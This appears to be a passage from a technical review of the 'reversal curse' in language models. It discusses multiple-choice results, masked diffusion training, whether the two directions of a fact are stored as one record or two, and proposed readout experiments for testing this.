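Multiple-choice tests seem to offer better evidence for a stored inverse, because the model doesn't have to come up with the name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same kind of fictional celebrities. They asked each question in an open form, which they scored by how many of the right answer's words appeared in the response, and also with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows the range across the six models, in percent:

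| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The fourth row is evidence against the apparent explanation for the second, that the models had stored the inverse but couldn't express it. If the options helped a model express a link from description to name, they should help most where training had built that link. Instead, the scores there fell sharply, with Vicuna-13B scoring 93.6% when it had to produce the name and 24.8% when it had to pick the name from four.

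A forward lookup from names explains all four rows. When the options are names, the model recalls the description that belongs to each and compares it with the question. This works only if training put names first, because a model trained with descriptions first can't get from a name to a description. Lin and colleagues found direct signs of this lookup when they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The fact started from a name in 70.5% to 100% of cases. Training for twenty passes through the description-first data instead of three didn't help, and neither did practice questions about other people.

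On this explanation, the options help because they are in the prompt, where the network can use them as starting points for lookup. Narrowing the choice without showing the names shouldn't help. This fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was not significantly more probable than a random one.

The same alternative explanation applies to the multiple-choice results from Calderon and colleagues. They found no gap between direct and reversed questions and took this as a sign that the models know the association in both directions, but a model that checked each option with a forward lookup would produce the same scores.

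### A readout for reversed questions

*Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more directly for the first account, that the information for a reversed answer may sometimes be present inside a model but hard to get at through ordinary text generation. Its method adds a structured readout to the model's internal representations, and the paper reports better access to reverse facts on inverse-relation benchmarks in a controlled retrieval setting. The subtitle refers to "adjoint" mappings. The adjoint of a real matrix is its transpose, so the idea may be related to Kohonen's memory matrix, whose transpose contains an inverse that the forward pass never uses.

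It is unclear from the paper's summary whether the readout was trained on the same reversed pairs it was tested on. If it was, it could have memorized them. If it was trained on reversed pairs of other entities, success would mean that it had learned a rule that generalizes, as in Wang and Sun's experiments, and that would be evidence of usable information in the network. Kim and colleagues' transposed relation matrices don't settle the question either, because the networks had learned those relations in both directions.

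What appears to be retrieval can also depend on a search through all the inputs. Let h(a) be the network's final vector after it reads a, and let u(b) be the unembedding vector for b. The forward logit of b is then u(b) · h(a). If h(a) has been saved for every candidate a, someone can compute all the dot products with u(b) at once and pick the a that gives the largest. This last step goes directly from b to a, but producing the saved vectors took n forward passes. A readout that compares u(b) with such vectors would succeed on any table that the network had learned forwards.

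### Masked training and the untrained word order

Some models that learn by filling in blanks can answer reversed questions after training on text in only one order, so they seem to learn the inverse without being trained on it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GLM with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters on facts that put the name first, with names and descriptions forming a bijection. Both models got 0% of the reversed questions right after next-token training, but 88% and 74% after training to fill in blanks.

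Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks. In training, they restore randomly hidden words using the context on both sides, so the sentence "A is B" can become the exercise "… is B" with the answer A. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain the models' success on reversed questions of the form "B is …", where the answer is still A but the clue B comes before the blank instead of after it.

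They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. The word B contributes

α · Y(A, B)

to the logit of A at the blank. Here α is the attention that the blank pays to B. Y is the product of the embedding, value and unembedding matrices, and its entry Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports the answer A. In many current models, the position of a word affects only the attention, so the same entry of Y serves both word orders.

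For example, suppose there are 100 possible answers, Y(A, B) is 10, and all the other answers have a logit of 0. If the blank gives B an attention weight of 0.9 in the trained order, A gets a probability of 99%. If the weight is only 0.5 in the reversed order, A still gets 60%.

Jeon and colleagues prove that training on one order helps the other. Let p and q be the model's probabilities for the possible answers in the trained and reversed order. For the column of Y that belongs to B, the inner product of the two gradients is the product of the two attention weights and

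(1 − p(A))(1 − q(A)) + Σ p(C)q(C),

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers C. Every term is positive, so a small enough step on that column to improve the trained order also improves the reversed one. The proof covers only this column, but in their trained models the full gradients were also positively aligned.

Their experiment used sequences with one lowercase letter, its uppercase partner to the right of it, and filler in every other position. The test reversed the order of the letters. Changing only the way the model represents position had a large effect:

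| One-layer model | Reversed order, length 10 | Reversed order, length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, learned vector for each position | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Masked, rotary encoding (RoPE) | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Masked, distance penalty (ALiBi) | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Next-token training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All four models scored above 97% in the trained order. The differences fit the theory. A learned position vector mixes position into the evidence from B, so no single entry of Y works for both orders. The other two encodings don't change that evidence. ALiBi only adds a distance penalty to the attention scores, while RoPE also changes how the query and key match.

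Masked training therefore trains the inverse too. To complete "… is B", the model must recover the mapping's input from its output, so training covers the inverse of every pair. Only the word order of the reversed question is new. The theory also places the forward fact and its inverse in separate entries of Y, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B). Each entry grows only when training hides its own answer, so Y(A, B) would not grow in a model that never had to fill in A.

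The transfer to a new word order is incomplete in large models. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on statements such as "A's parent is B" and then on questions in the same direction. It correctly answered 92% of questions like "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7% of those like "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of those like "Whose parent is B?". However, it also scored 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the trained question. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

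### One entry or two

A network that learns both directions of a fact from masked training might store them as a single record or as two separate entries. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* concludes that the evidence fits two entries better. It covers four benchmarks and two kinds of masked training, one for models that see the context on both sides and one for decoder-only models. On the fictional celebrities, models trained in these two ways scored 86.4% and 45.0%, respectively, in reverse.

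For each of 20 facts, the first measurement compares the perceptrons' hidden activations for "A > …" and "B < …" at the point where the model fills in the answer. It uses cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. In both kinds of model, the activations for the reversed fact were far from those for the forward fact. In the model with context on both sides, they were about as far away as those for an unrelated fact.

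The second measurement tests whether activations differ in a consistent way between a fact and its reverse. The study subtracted the activations for the reversed fact from those for the forward fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. It then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the decoder-only model, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversed pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. In the other model, it mainly confused reversed pairs with pairs of facts about the same entity.

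These measurements are weaker evidence for separate storage than they seem, because a network with a single record per pair could produce the same results. In the scheme where each pair has one random code u, the vector for a is (u, 0) and the vector for b is (0, u). If the activations at the blank are the vector of the answer, they are (0, u) for the forward question and (u, 0) for the reversed one, which are perpendicular. The difference between them is (−u, u), while the difference between two forward facts with codes u and v is (0, u − v). If a code is as likely as its negative, both kinds of difference average to zero, and with enough data the logistic regression finds no direction that separates them. The two questions still share one code, and swapping the halves of the vector turns one answer into the other.

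The paper notes that its probes can't rule out a nonlinear mapping between the two directions, but the example shows that they can also miss a linear one. A better probe would fit a matrix from forward activations to reversed ones on some facts and test it on others.

The study's behavioral results are more convincing. Reversal failed whenever the model was never trained to predict the source A, and a further test found the same kind of failure on forward questions. In that test, the model trained on complete sentences "A > B" but only had to fill in A or the relation, with B always visible. It scored 0% when it had to produce B after "A >", so seeing B as context hadn't taught it to produce B. Models that could answer "B < …" never gave A as the answer to "B > …", so they had learned more than that A and B belong together.

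This limitation matters most when a table uses separate tokens for inputs and outputs, because forward-only training then never requires the model to output an input token. If the table maps a set of tokens to itself, every token also appears as an output. But practice producing a token isn't enough for the model to recall it in the reverse direction. Gemini had practiced producing all the celebrities' names at random, and without reasoning it still couldn't produce the right name from a celebrity's description.

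### Measuring a single pass

The inverse is certain to be absent from the forward pass on b if inputs and outputs use separate tokens, the network has separate embedding and unembedding vectors, and nothing follows b in training. Forward-only training then leaves the embedding of every b untrained, so those embeddings would fit any other pairing of the tokens equally well. A readout trained on the activations for some of the b's can only guess the partners of the rest. Running the network on all n inputs still recovers the inverse.

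The answer is less clear if the network uses one vector for both roles. A training step on the pair (a, b) adds

η(1 − p) h(a)

to the vector for b as an answer, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability of b. If that vector also serves as the embedding of b, a later reversed question starts from a vector that contains a trace of a. The 24-layer networks that Zhu and colleagues trained shared their vectors in this way and still answered reversed questions at chance level. The trace, if it survived training, didn't reach the output, but it may have been readable inside the network.

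A small readout trained on the frozen network's activations could distinguish the two accounts. After forward-only training on a random table, the experimenter records the activations after each b, trains the readout on half of the pairs to predict the vector for a, and tests whether it picks the right a for the other half. The target should be the vector that a had before training, because the trained vector may encode b, which would let the readout find a by searching the candidates for a match. Accuracy above chance would show that the inverse was present but unread. Failure would be evidence of absence only if the same readout succeeded on a network also trained on the reversed pairs.

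For networks that already answer in both directions, an experimenter could find the hidden units that one forward answer depends on, switch them off and test the reversed question. If the network stores the fact once, it should get both directions wrong but still answer correctly about other facts. If it stores the two directions separately, it should still answer the reversed question correctly.
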